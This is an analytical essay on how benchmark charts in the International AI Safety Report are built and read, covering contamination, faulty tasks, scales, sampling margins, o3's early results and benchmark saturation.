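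Memorisation raises scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username rules, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. A model that has memorised the original fix can also pass an unfair test, because it can reproduce the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. So a rising score may reflect better programming, better recall or both.

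OpenAI published this audit on 23 February 2026, 20 days after the 2026 Report, so Bengio and colleagues could not have used it. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and has since audited that set too.

### MATH and AIME

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions, rated by difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5. Each answer is a number or short expression, which the tester compares with the reference answer without marking the working. Hendrycks and colleagues reported scores of about 40% for a computer science doctoral student who was not especially fond of mathematics and 90% for a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. These two results give a sense of the difficulty, but two people are too few for a reliable expert baseline.

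The line labelled "MATH" in the 2026 Report probably covers only part of the benchmark. Its data come from Epoch AI, whose own tests use only MATH Level 5, which it describes as the hardest questions in the set. The 2025 Report seems to describe a rise in scores on the whole benchmark, so joining the two series without checking this could be misleading.

Epoch AI warns that contamination is a particular concern for MATH Level 5, because developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. Outsiders can't easily investigate, since Epoch AI is withholding the detailed records of these runs while it discusses copyright. MATH results do clearly show how much reasoning systems improved performance on problems of this kind.

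AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students. AIME 2024 has two papers of 15 questions each, so each of the 30 questions is worth about 3.3 percentage points. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking simple and lucky guesses rare.

The first question of 2024 is about a woman who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop on the way. At her usual speed, the outing takes four hours, including the stop. If she walks two kilometres an hour faster, it takes two hours and 24 minutes, with a stop of the same length. The question is how many minutes it would take at half a kilometre an hour faster than usual. Comparing the two outings gives a usual speed of 2.5 kilometres an hour and a stop of 24 minutes. At three kilometres an hour, she needs 180 minutes for the walk and 204 in total. Later questions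 are much harder, but their answers are also whole numbers.

AIME tests whether a system can find a short route to a numerical answer. It does not test proofs, because a correct answer earns full marks however the system reached it. The 2024 questions and answers are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Epoch AI tests models on a mock version of the exam, so its scores are not interchangeable with the AIME 2024 scores in the International AI Safety Report.

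### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with expert mathematicians, who wrote original problems. Most of the problems are unpublished, which limits contamination. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

One of the few public problems, in *Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture. It starts with a prime number *p* and a number *a* that *p* does not divide, and defines the smallest power of *a* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For *p* = 7 and *a* = 2, this is the third power, because 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. University students learn this definition early, but the problem then adds a more complicated version, which causes most of the difficulty.

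The model may reason at length and run Python code as it works. It submits its answer as a short program that must produce the result within 30 seconds, and it gets one point for a correct result and none otherwise. Epoch AI allows up to a million tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) per problem, but the model has to submit an answer after 660,000. As with AIME, nobody marks the reasoning, so a model can get the point by spotting a numerical pattern it cannot prove, although a mathematics journal would require a proof.

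### How hard are the FrontierMath problems?

In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe FrontierMath as about 25% Olympiad-level, 50% graduate-level and 25% research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* instead describes only Tier 4 as research-level mathematics, while Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. When the 2026 Report came out, Tier 4 had 50 of the 350 problems, or 14%.

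The split in the 2026 Report probably covers Tiers 1, 2 and 3 but not Tier 4. If so, its "research-level" quarter consists of problems that Epoch AI considers suitable for advanced graduate students, and the description makes the benchmark sound somewhat harder than Epoch AI's own account does. "Olympiad-level" and "undergraduate" also mean different things, since Olympiad problems need great ingenuity but little mathematics beyond school.

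In the same edition, the expert forecast of 75% by 2030 is for "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems." This could mean only the easiest tier, or it could loosely mean Tiers 1 to 3 together. A score of 75% on the easiest problems would be a much smaller achievement than 75% on a set that extends to advanced graduate work. Checking the forecast against later scores therefore requires the exact question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its experts.

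### Errors in FrontierMath, and OpenAI's access

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4.

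Every FrontierMath score in the International AI Safety Report predates these corrections. The upward trend is still real, since models could earn points only by matching the answer key and most of the problems were sound, but the errors do affect how high the scores could go. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the old version, below the 75% that experts forecast for 2030. Scores on the corrected version are not directly comparable with those in the charts.

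Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained its models on them, but it means that keeping the problems secret offers less assurance for OpenAI's models than for its competitors' models. The FrontierMath result that stood out in the Chair's note came from OpenAI's o3.

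### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each task shows several pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. It might be to fill in each closed shape or to continue a pattern. The system must then apply the rule to a new grid. The answer counts only if every square is right, so guessing rarely works.

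ARC-AGI tasks need no specialist knowledge, so the natural comparison is with ordinary people rather than experts. Most of the other charted tests, by contrast, reward knowledge that a model could have learned from textbooks.

The chart in the Chair's note uses a set of 100 tasks that its legend calls the "semi-secret evaluation". The organisers don't publish these tasks, but they have to send them to a company's servers to test its models, so the tasks aren't fully secret. In the caption, Bengio notes that o3 and some other recent models benefited from better scaffolding and more test-time compute. The jump in the ARC-AGI score thus reflects what o3 could do with a lot of computing power. It is evidence of progress on a kind of puzzle that earlier models found very hard, but Bengio noted that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, particularly on open-ended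 tasks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects than the other six benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The public set has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, and about 14% require the system to understand an image. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones.

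One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near the tail of hummingbirds. Another gives a verse of a psalm in Biblical Hebrew and asks for all the syllables that end in a consonant, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. A second AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks whether the answer agrees with the reference. It can match a fraction to an equal decimal, which a simple text comparison would miss.

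The first scores were low partly by design. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and questions that the models could answer were rejected, so those models were bound to do badly on the benchmark. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety and its partners also caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress, which applies to the lowest scores in the First Key Update's chart.

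The benchmark has no expert baseline, so it cannot show when AI matched specialists. No single person could do well across all its subjects, so a fair baseline would need specialists in each. According to its developers, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a system could do research on its own.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) checked all 2,500 questions and confirmed only 668 as they stood. It revised and then confirmed another 1,143, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. A revision does not always mean that the answer was wrong, because the paper also checked the questions and the explanations that accompany the answers. After the revisions, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items that had a faulty question or answer. The scores in the First Key Update's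 chart may therefore substantially understate what the models knew.

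## How are the score charts drawn, and how does the drawing shape the message?

Most of the score charts in the International AI Safety Report show time on the horizontal axis and the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a system solved on the vertical axis. The writers have to decide which systems to include, what date to give each one, what scale to use and how much to tell readers about uncertainty. These decisions affect how fast AI seems to improve, even when every score is correct.

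### Which systems the charts include

The chart in the Chair's note covers "notable" models, and the main chart in the 2026 Report covers "leading" systems, but neither caption defines its term. One possible rule is to plot every system that set a new record. Another is to plot the best system from each large developer every few months, which would also show how far the other developers were behind the leader. Without knowing the rule, a reader can't tell whether a gap between two points means that nobody released a model or that the new models were no better.

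The Chair's note compares o3 only with other general-purpose models, which suits a report about general-purpose AI but makes the ARC-AGI puzzles look further out of reach than they were. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a large group of competition entries, combined, could score 81% on its private test set with little computing power. That figure is only roughly comparable with o3's score because it comes from a different set of puzzles.

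The choice of period has a similar effect. The First Key Update's chart of SWE-bench Verified starts at 41% in late 2024 and ends above 60% less than a year later. Bengio and colleagues add in the text that the best models had solved almost none of these tasks at the beginning of 2024, so the chart leaves out most of the rise.

Readers also need something to compare a score with. The caption of the GPQA Diamond chart in the 2025 Report mentions random guessing and experts with a PhD. The 2026 Report cites its main chart when stating that AI performs at or above the level of human experts, but the caption gives no human score for any of the four benchmarks. By contrast, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, plots its own chemistry and biology results against expert scores of 48% and 38%.

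The chart covering 1998 to 2024 compares AI results with human performance. Kiela and colleagues, who compiled the older results, set the first AI result on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0, so −0.5 means that AI has closed half of the original gap. This scale allows handwriting and reading tests to appear on the same chart, but it also makes the slope of each line depend partly on how badly the first system did.

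### Why a line through the best scores can only rise

A line that connects record scores can never fall. If the scores in order of release are *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, the record after *n* systems is:

record = the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

A line that tracks the record score rises when a new model beats the record and otherwise stays flat, even if most new models are worse than the old ones. The evidence of progress is therefore the size and frequency of the steps, not the fact that the line rises.

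Plotting record scores still makes sense for readers who want to know what AI can do at its best, but it is less useful for judging the typical product. For example, the caption of the First Key Update's SWE-bench chart describes what "the best systems" can solve, and many people use cheaper systems.

Records also favour lucky results, because a score that is too high stays on a record line until another system beats it, while a score that is too low never appears there. Suppose ten equally good models would each average 70% over many sets of 198 questions like those in GPQA Diamond. On any one set, a model's score would typically differ from 70% by about three points, and the highest of the ten scores would average about 75%. The real effect is smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and Epoch AI averages 16 runs for most of them.

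### Three GPQA scores on four scales

The GPQA Diamond chart in the 2025 Report shows how much the scale matters. Its caption gives scores of 33% for GPT-4 in June 2023, 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for the o1 preview in September 2024. The first gain is 16 percentage points and the second is 21.

After correcting for lucky guesses among the four options, the three scores become about 11%, 32% and 60%. The gains grow to 21 and 28 points, but the second is still about 1.3 times the first because the correction multiplies both gains by the same factor.

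Log-odds stretch the scale unevenly. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are useful because a percentage score has a ceiling. Going from 90% to 95% halves a system's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Both are five-point gains, but the first is a gain of 0.75 in log-odds and the second 0.20. The gains between the three GPQA scores are 0.67 and 0.89 in log-odds.

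It is also possible to correct for guessing first and then take the log-odds, which is more appropriate for a multiple-choice test. This reverses the order of the gains:

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1 preview | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 33 | 49 | 70 | 16 | 21 |
| Corrected for guessing | 11 | 32 | 60 | 21 | 28 |
| Log-odds | −0.71 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
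| Log-odds after correction | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.41 | 1.37 | 1.16 |

The o1 preview brought the bigger improvement on three of the scales, and GPT-4o on the fourth. But the o1 preview's improvement was faster on all four, because it took only four months, compared with 11 for GPT-4o's. It was about 3.6 times as fast in percentage points and 2.3 times as fast in log-odds after the correction.

That comparison still covers only three models, all from OpenAI. Bengio attributes part of the second gain to the o1 preview's long chain of thought. A one-off change of method could produce the same pattern as a lasting acceleration, and three points are too few to tell them apart.

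### How much could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions that its designers might have asked. With a different sample of equal difficulty, the same system would get a slightly different score. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For GPQA Diamond, *p* is 0.70 and *n* is 198. The square root is about 0.033, which gives a margin of about six percentage points either way. For a score of 60% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the margin is about four points, and it hardly changes with the 484 tasks that Epoch AI runs. Small tests have much larger margins:

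| Benchmark | Items | Example score | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 83% | ±13 |
| ARC-AGI, semi-secret set | 100 | 76% | ±8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 70% | ±6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60% | ±4 |
| FrontierMath, private problems | 290 | 10% | ±3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 26% | ±2 |

Chance can't explain the main trends, because the rises from 49% to 70% on GPQA Diamond and from 41% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified are far too large. But chance matters when two scores are close. The o1 preview's 70% is compatible with anything from about 64% to 76%, a range that includes both of the original expert scores, so sampling error alone makes the date when AI "matched" experts uncertain.

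These margins cover only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, not wrong answer keys, contamination or a weak scaffold. Epoch AI runs the same test many times, which averages out the variation in a model's answers, but the 198 questions stay the same.

Epoch AI publishes a margin of error with many of its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% (±3%) on the private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% (±6%) on those of Tier 4, the hardest group. These margins match one standard error, which is about half of a 95% margin. Tier 4 has only 48 private problems, so a score of 19% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. The captions of the GPQA Diamond chart, the chart in the Chair's note and the main 2026 chart give no margins.

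### The o3 chart in the Chair's note

The chart in the Chair's note is the most striking in the series and the one most closely tested since. It covers June 2023 to December 2024, and a shaded region separates o3's results from the previous best. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, after the cut-off for evidence, and the British government published the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on 29 January.

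OpenAI presented most of o3's scores itself. The exception was ARC-AGI, which ARC Prize ran. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogged during the announcement, recorded the slide with the AIME result. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Introduces o3 Pushing the Boundaries of AI Reasoning* lists the scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | o3, December 2024 | Earlier result | Who tested o3 |
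|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 83.3% (o1) | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 48.9% (o1) | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | 2.0% (previous best) | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI, semi-secret set | 75.7% and 87.5% | 5% (GPT-4o) | ARC Prize |

The caption lists its sources at the end, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Epoch AI and Chollet. It does not match them to data points, so a reader can't tell a developer's own score from an independent one.

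The dates are not consistent either. Bengio states that o3 appears at its announcement date and the other models at their release dates. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, almost four months after announcing it. The announcement came three months after the o1 preview of September 2024 and the release seven months after it, so using the announcement date makes the same improvement look more than twice as fast. A good argument for using that date is that the ability already existed in December, but other companies' models also existed before their release, and the chart still plots them at their release dates.

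The choice of scale also affects this chart. Scores rose by about 23 percentage points on both FrontierMath, from 2.0% to 25.2%, and SWE-bench Verified, from o1's 48.9% to 71.7%. In log-odds, the gain is 2.8 on FrontierMath but only 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. A reader comparing heights on a percentage scale would miss how much more unusual the FrontierMath result was.

### The computing power behind the ARC-AGI score

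At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of test-time compute. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The larger run used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of roughly five points for each tenfold increase in compute.

The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens for the 100 puzzles, and the larger one used 5.7 billion, or 57 million per puzzle. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. Its first estimate for the larger run was about $3,000 per puzzle. In the spring of 2025 it raised this to as much as $30,000, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize revised its figures again in December 2025 and now gives $4,560 per puzzle for the larger run and $26 for the smaller one.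 By comparison, it had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which are separate from the 100 test puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

Bengio's caption mentions the extra test-time compute but not its scale. ARC Prize had already published the 172-fold difference in compute, and seeing that figure would probably change how a reader interprets the jump in scores.

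### What later tests of o3 found

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one in the chart. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had adapted the released version for chat and other products, and that this version would use less test-time compute than the December one. On the same set of 100 puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at its "low" reasoning setting and 53% at "medium".

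At the "high" setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct, which looks close to the December result. ARC Prize refused to rank the score because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be the easier ones. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the FrontierMath result also fell, from OpenAI's figure of more than 25% to about 10% when Epoch AI tested the released model. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a stronger scaffold, allowed more test-time compute, or ran the model on a different set of problems. OpenAI had used 180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI used 290 from a later one.

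The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 again would score about 16% on the 290 even if it failed every new problem. Epoch AI did remove ten problems from the private set to publish them, but even if o3 had solved all ten, the score would still be at least 12%. So the model or the test conditions must also have contributed to the gap, unless Epoch AI had replaced many of the original problems.

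OpenAI had given a lower score from the start. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He didn't know what the higher scores meant, but suggested they might have come from extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding or a majority vote among many answers. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. The later result for o3 therefore seems to reflect more ordinary test conditions rather than refute OpenAI's claim. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, likewise said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use.

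### Developers' scores and independent scores

Differences between testers also make scores hard to compare across editions. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024, but ten months later the First Key Update gave "over 60%" for the top models. The lower figure probably reflects differences in testing rather than a decline in programming ability, since the First Key Update used Epoch AI's tests, which had a different scaffold and did not include the unreleased o3.

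GPQA Diamond scores also differ between testers. OpenAI's slide lists the o1 preview at 78.3%, while Epoch AI's score in the 2025 Report is 70%. This eight-point gap is larger than the sampling margin and about as large as many of the gaps between competing models.

Independent tests also have problems, although Epoch AI documents many of them. When it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, connection errors persisted on 21 of the 290 problems, and it counted those as wrong. On 13 November 2025, it raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models kept running out, then retested only a selection of recent, high-performing models. The main 2026 chart ends that month, so some of its latest FrontierMath scores may come from tests with the higher limit and most of the older ones from tests with the lower limit. If so, part of the rise at the end of the chart is due to the higher limit.

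Payment can also complicate independence. The developer xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI reported that it kept full editorial control and publishes all results. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, which suggests that the payment did not lead to favourable treatment.

Developers' figures can change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model in September 2026. In one of the comparisons with other models, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in an afternoon and rose to 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test, was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI responded that such adjustments between draft and final version are normal, and noted that ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful setup. The headline result held up,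 but a chart made on the first afternoon would have shown the wrong score for Anthropic's model.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, which further complicates the FrontierMath point in the Chair's note. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before introducing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive permission until shortly before the o3 announcement.

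The Decoder reported that OpenAI's involvement became public on 20 December, the day of the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it. Even in December, Epoch AI had not explained that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions. It later acknowledged that it should have communicated with the mathematicians more systematically and transparently. By 21 January 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

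This was eight days before the 2025 Report came out. The Chair's note does not mention the funding or the access. Epoch AI was still preparing the holdout set, so nobody could yet use it to check the o3 result. The released model's lower score has simpler explanations than training on the answers. But a reader of the chart had no way to know that the company that made the model had also run the test, funded the benchmark and seen the solutions.

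### Was it right to chart o3 early?

The case for including o3 is that governments were about to meet in Paris and the next publication in the series did not appear until October. Without the note, the 2025 Report would have left out the most important result of the previous two months. Bengio also called the scores "early test results", identified o3 as unreleased and cautioned that its real-world abilities were unknown.

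Later progress supports his main conclusion that the pace of advances might stay high or even increase. The released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, which was still five times the previous best. Stewart reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the corrected version by June 2026. The chart overstated what the models available to people in early 2025 could do, but it correctly showed that scores were rising.

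The case against the chart is that it combines released models with an unreleased one, developers' scores with independent ones, and ordinary test conditions with extremely expensive ones, so the height of the jump depends on these differences as well as on ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that results from unpublished models call for caution. Readers also tend to miss warnings in a caption. Jackson (2025), in *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, opened with o3's breakthrough on a test that many experts had thought "out of reach".

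The arguments against including o3 are mostly about how Bengio drew the chart, and he could have addressed them without leaving the model out. He could have used a hollow marker for the unreleased model and a second symbol for scores reported by the developer. Plotting two ARC-AGI points with their computing costs would have shown how much the extra attempts improved the score. The caption could also have disclosed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Including o3 was the better choice because the early results were important and the missing details were already public, but the chart needed these additions.

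### One model with many scores

A chart in the 2026 Report helps explain why o3's scores varied so much. It plots the scores of a single model, s1, as researchers give it more test-time compute, rather than comparing models over time. The scores rise on both AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by training an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They then used a method they call "budget forcing" to control how long it reasoned without changing the model itself. If the model reaches the limit, their software cuts off the reasoning and makes it answer. If the model tries to finish early, the software can block the ending and add the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work and correct a mistake.

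Extending the reasoning in this way raised s1's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. The exam has 30 questions, so the gain is only two more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The rise across a range of settings and on two benchmarks is more convincing than that one comparison.

A reasoning system's score depends on how much it reasons, and a chart with one point per model shows the score at only one setting. The choice of setting can change how two models rank. One might do better when both have to answer quickly, and the other when both can reason for an hour. If a tester runs each model at a different setting, the chart may mainly show which model was allowed to reason more.

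The same problem can affect the trend over time. If testers allow newer models more computing power for each question, the line rises partly because the models are better and partly because they use more computing power. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits on test-time compute changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the best systems appeared to be improving. The last finding matters most for the International AI Safety Report because its charts mainly show how fast AI is improving.

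The 2026 Report recognises part of this, noting that a reasoning system's effective capabilities can improve after its initial development as people give it more computing power. A score from the month of release may therefore understate what a well-funded user could get from the same model a year later, which is a particular concern for dangerous abilities. A score from a very expensive run, on the other hand, overstates what someone on a small budget could get.

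One remedy is to test every model with the same budget, although any fixed budget will suit some models better than others. Another is to plot a curve of score against cost for each model. ARC Prize took a step in this direction after its first test of o3, when it began requiring its reported results to include efficiency, such as the cost of computing. The main chart in the 2026 Report shows when a system reached a score but not how much computing power it needed.

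## How does the report tell readers that a benchmark is used up?

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them or shows progress. The main chart in the 2026 Report does not mark saturated benchmarks. Readers have to infer saturation from a general remark about outdated tests, from the scores themselves, and from which tests appear only in the text.

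### High scores, human level and memorised answers

Saturation requires both high scores and little separation between the leading systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, includes benchmarks that meet only one of these conditions. On TaxEval, a set of tax questions, the 15 best models all score between 74% and 77%, but about a quarter of the marks remain, so a better model could still pull ahead unless the remaining questions are faulty. On ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, the best model scored 84.6% in February 2026 and the fifteenth scored 38.5%, so the test still separated the models well even though the leader was fairly near the top.

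A benchmark can still show progress after AI reaches human level. Stanford HAI puts the experts' score on GPQA Diamond at 81.2%, which OpenAI's o3 passed in late 2024 with 87.7%. The best score then rose to 93% by the end of 2025, about a year later. The 81.2% is higher than any of the three expert scores discussed earlier. It also implies that the Diamond set includes some questions that an expert first answered incorrectly.

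Contamination can push scores towards the maximum, but a test can be contaminated without being saturated. SWE-bench Verified showed signs of memorisation in 2025, when the best models solved little more than 60% of its tasks. Models can also saturate a test without having memorised its answers. According to Stanford HAI, the best accuracy on MathArena rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that score, because MathArena tests models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place, which leaves little time for the answers to enter training data.

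### Why the attainable maximum can be below 100%

A perfect system loses marks if the answer key is wrong, if a question has no right answer or if a hidden test demands something that the task did not mention. Suppose that a share *f* of the tasks is faulty, and that a sound answer to a faulty task still earns the mark with probability *g*. Then:

attainable maximum = 1 − *f* × (1 − *g*)

If 5% of the tasks are faulty and a sound answer to them never earns the mark, the maximum is 95%.

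One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a SymPy function called `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of these bugs, but the hidden tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Graders can also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grader had mishandled one of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Three OpenAI models, one of them at three reasoning settings, had already solved it, and Epoch AI raised their scores.

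Nobody knows a benchmark's exact maximum achievable score without checking every task, so published estimates are rough. LabIndex says Epoch AI estimates the maximum for GPQA Diamond at about 95%, but LabIndex is an anonymous website and therefore a weak source. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks and is highest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a method flags as most suspicious. If that is the meaning here, the 42% is 21 of the 50 flagged questions, and the maximum on GSM8K could be far above 58%.

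How much a late gain means depends on the highest score a system can fairly reach. OpenAI notes that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. If the maximum were 100%, those six points would have closed about a quarter of the remaining gap. But OpenAI's audit found at least 82 seriously faulty tasks among the 500. If no system could fairly pass those tasks, the maximum would be about 84%, and the same gain would have closed about 70% of the gap.

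An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, well above that estimated maximum. It passed about 470 tasks, whereas a system that failed all 82 faulty ones could pass only 418. The model must therefore have passed at least 50 of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. It may have memorized the original fixes or guessed what the tests required, or some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought. An estimated maximum is a useful warning about a benchmark, but not a hard limit.

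### What the 2026 Report says about worn-out tests

The word "saturation" does not appear in the 2026 Report's sections on current capabilities and capabilities by 2030. "Ceiling" appears only in a passage about what would happen to AI progress if investment fell. "Outdated" appears twice in section 1.2, the second time where Bengio and colleagues describe people's understanding of the field as fragmented and often outdated.

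The section comes closest to warning about saturation when Bengio and colleagues write that "many common capability evaluations are outdated", suffer from contamination or cover a narrow set of tasks, but they do not name any of these evaluations. The main chart follows shortly afterwards, and its caption describes its four tests as "key benchmarks" with "challenging problems". A reader could reasonably conclude that the outdated tests are other ones.

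That conclusion would be wrong for MATH. OpenAI's o1 was already scoring near the maximum by the end of 2024, more than a year before the 2026 Report came out. Scores on GPQA Diamond were also close to the maximum by then. The text states that leading models score over 80% on GPQA and exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, but this describes performance relative to humans and doesn't show readers how much further the line can rise.

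The technical supplement to section 1.3 contains a better clue. Its last part, "Understanding current hard benchmarks", covers only the time-horizon tasks and FrontierMath, which implies that the writers no longer considered MATH, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified hard. But the supplement comes well after the chart, and the chart's caption does not refer to it.

The long charts in the Interim Report and the 2025 Report instead had a line for human performance. The line showed when AI had outscored people on a test, but not how much higher scores could go.

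### Which tests stay in the charts, and which disappear

In the 2026 chart, the most helpful sign that a benchmark is used up is the pairing of MATH with FrontierMath. Both test mathematics, but models were already close to the top score on MATH, while FrontierMath was still hard for them. Readers who compare the two lines can see that a flat line for MATH does not mean progress in mathematics has stopped, though the caption does not explain this.

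A benchmark's disappearance from the charts can also suggest that it is saturated, but it isn't a reliable sign. MMLU went from the charts to a single sentence, and someone who follows the whole series could infer that the test was saturated. But Humanity's Last Exam also disappeared from the charts when the best models still failed most of its questions.

### The warning about text overlap

The most specific warning beside any of the score charts is about contamination. Right after the First Key Update's chart of SWE-bench Verified, Bengio writes that readers should interpret benchmark results carefully and cites the analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap with the benchmark's problems.

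The analysis compares this 35% overlap with the 18% overlap for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. Programmers solve common problems in similar ways, so a model can reproduce some text without having seen the task. Overlap well above 18% is harder to explain by this similarity alone. But 35% is the highest value the researchers found, not an average, and it does not show how many points memorisation added to a score. A model may also remember the description of a fault without remembering the repair.

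OpenAI looked for memorised repairs more directly in its 2026 audit. It gave GPT-5 the number, description, original repair and tests for each task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the same details from another model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much new information the other model had produced. In the cases that looked most serious, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. This method can show that a model has seen a task, but like the overlap figure, it doesn't give a corrected score.

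The 2026 Report charts SWE-bench Verified again but omits the overlap figure. Section 1.2 discusses contamination only in general terms, so a reader who skipped the First Key Update would not know that the problem affected one of the four charted tests.

### When each test stopped separating the leaders

The table gives a dated history for each of the seven main benchmarks in the charts. The dates in the last column are estimates based on the scores. Testers used different methods, so small differences within a row mean little.

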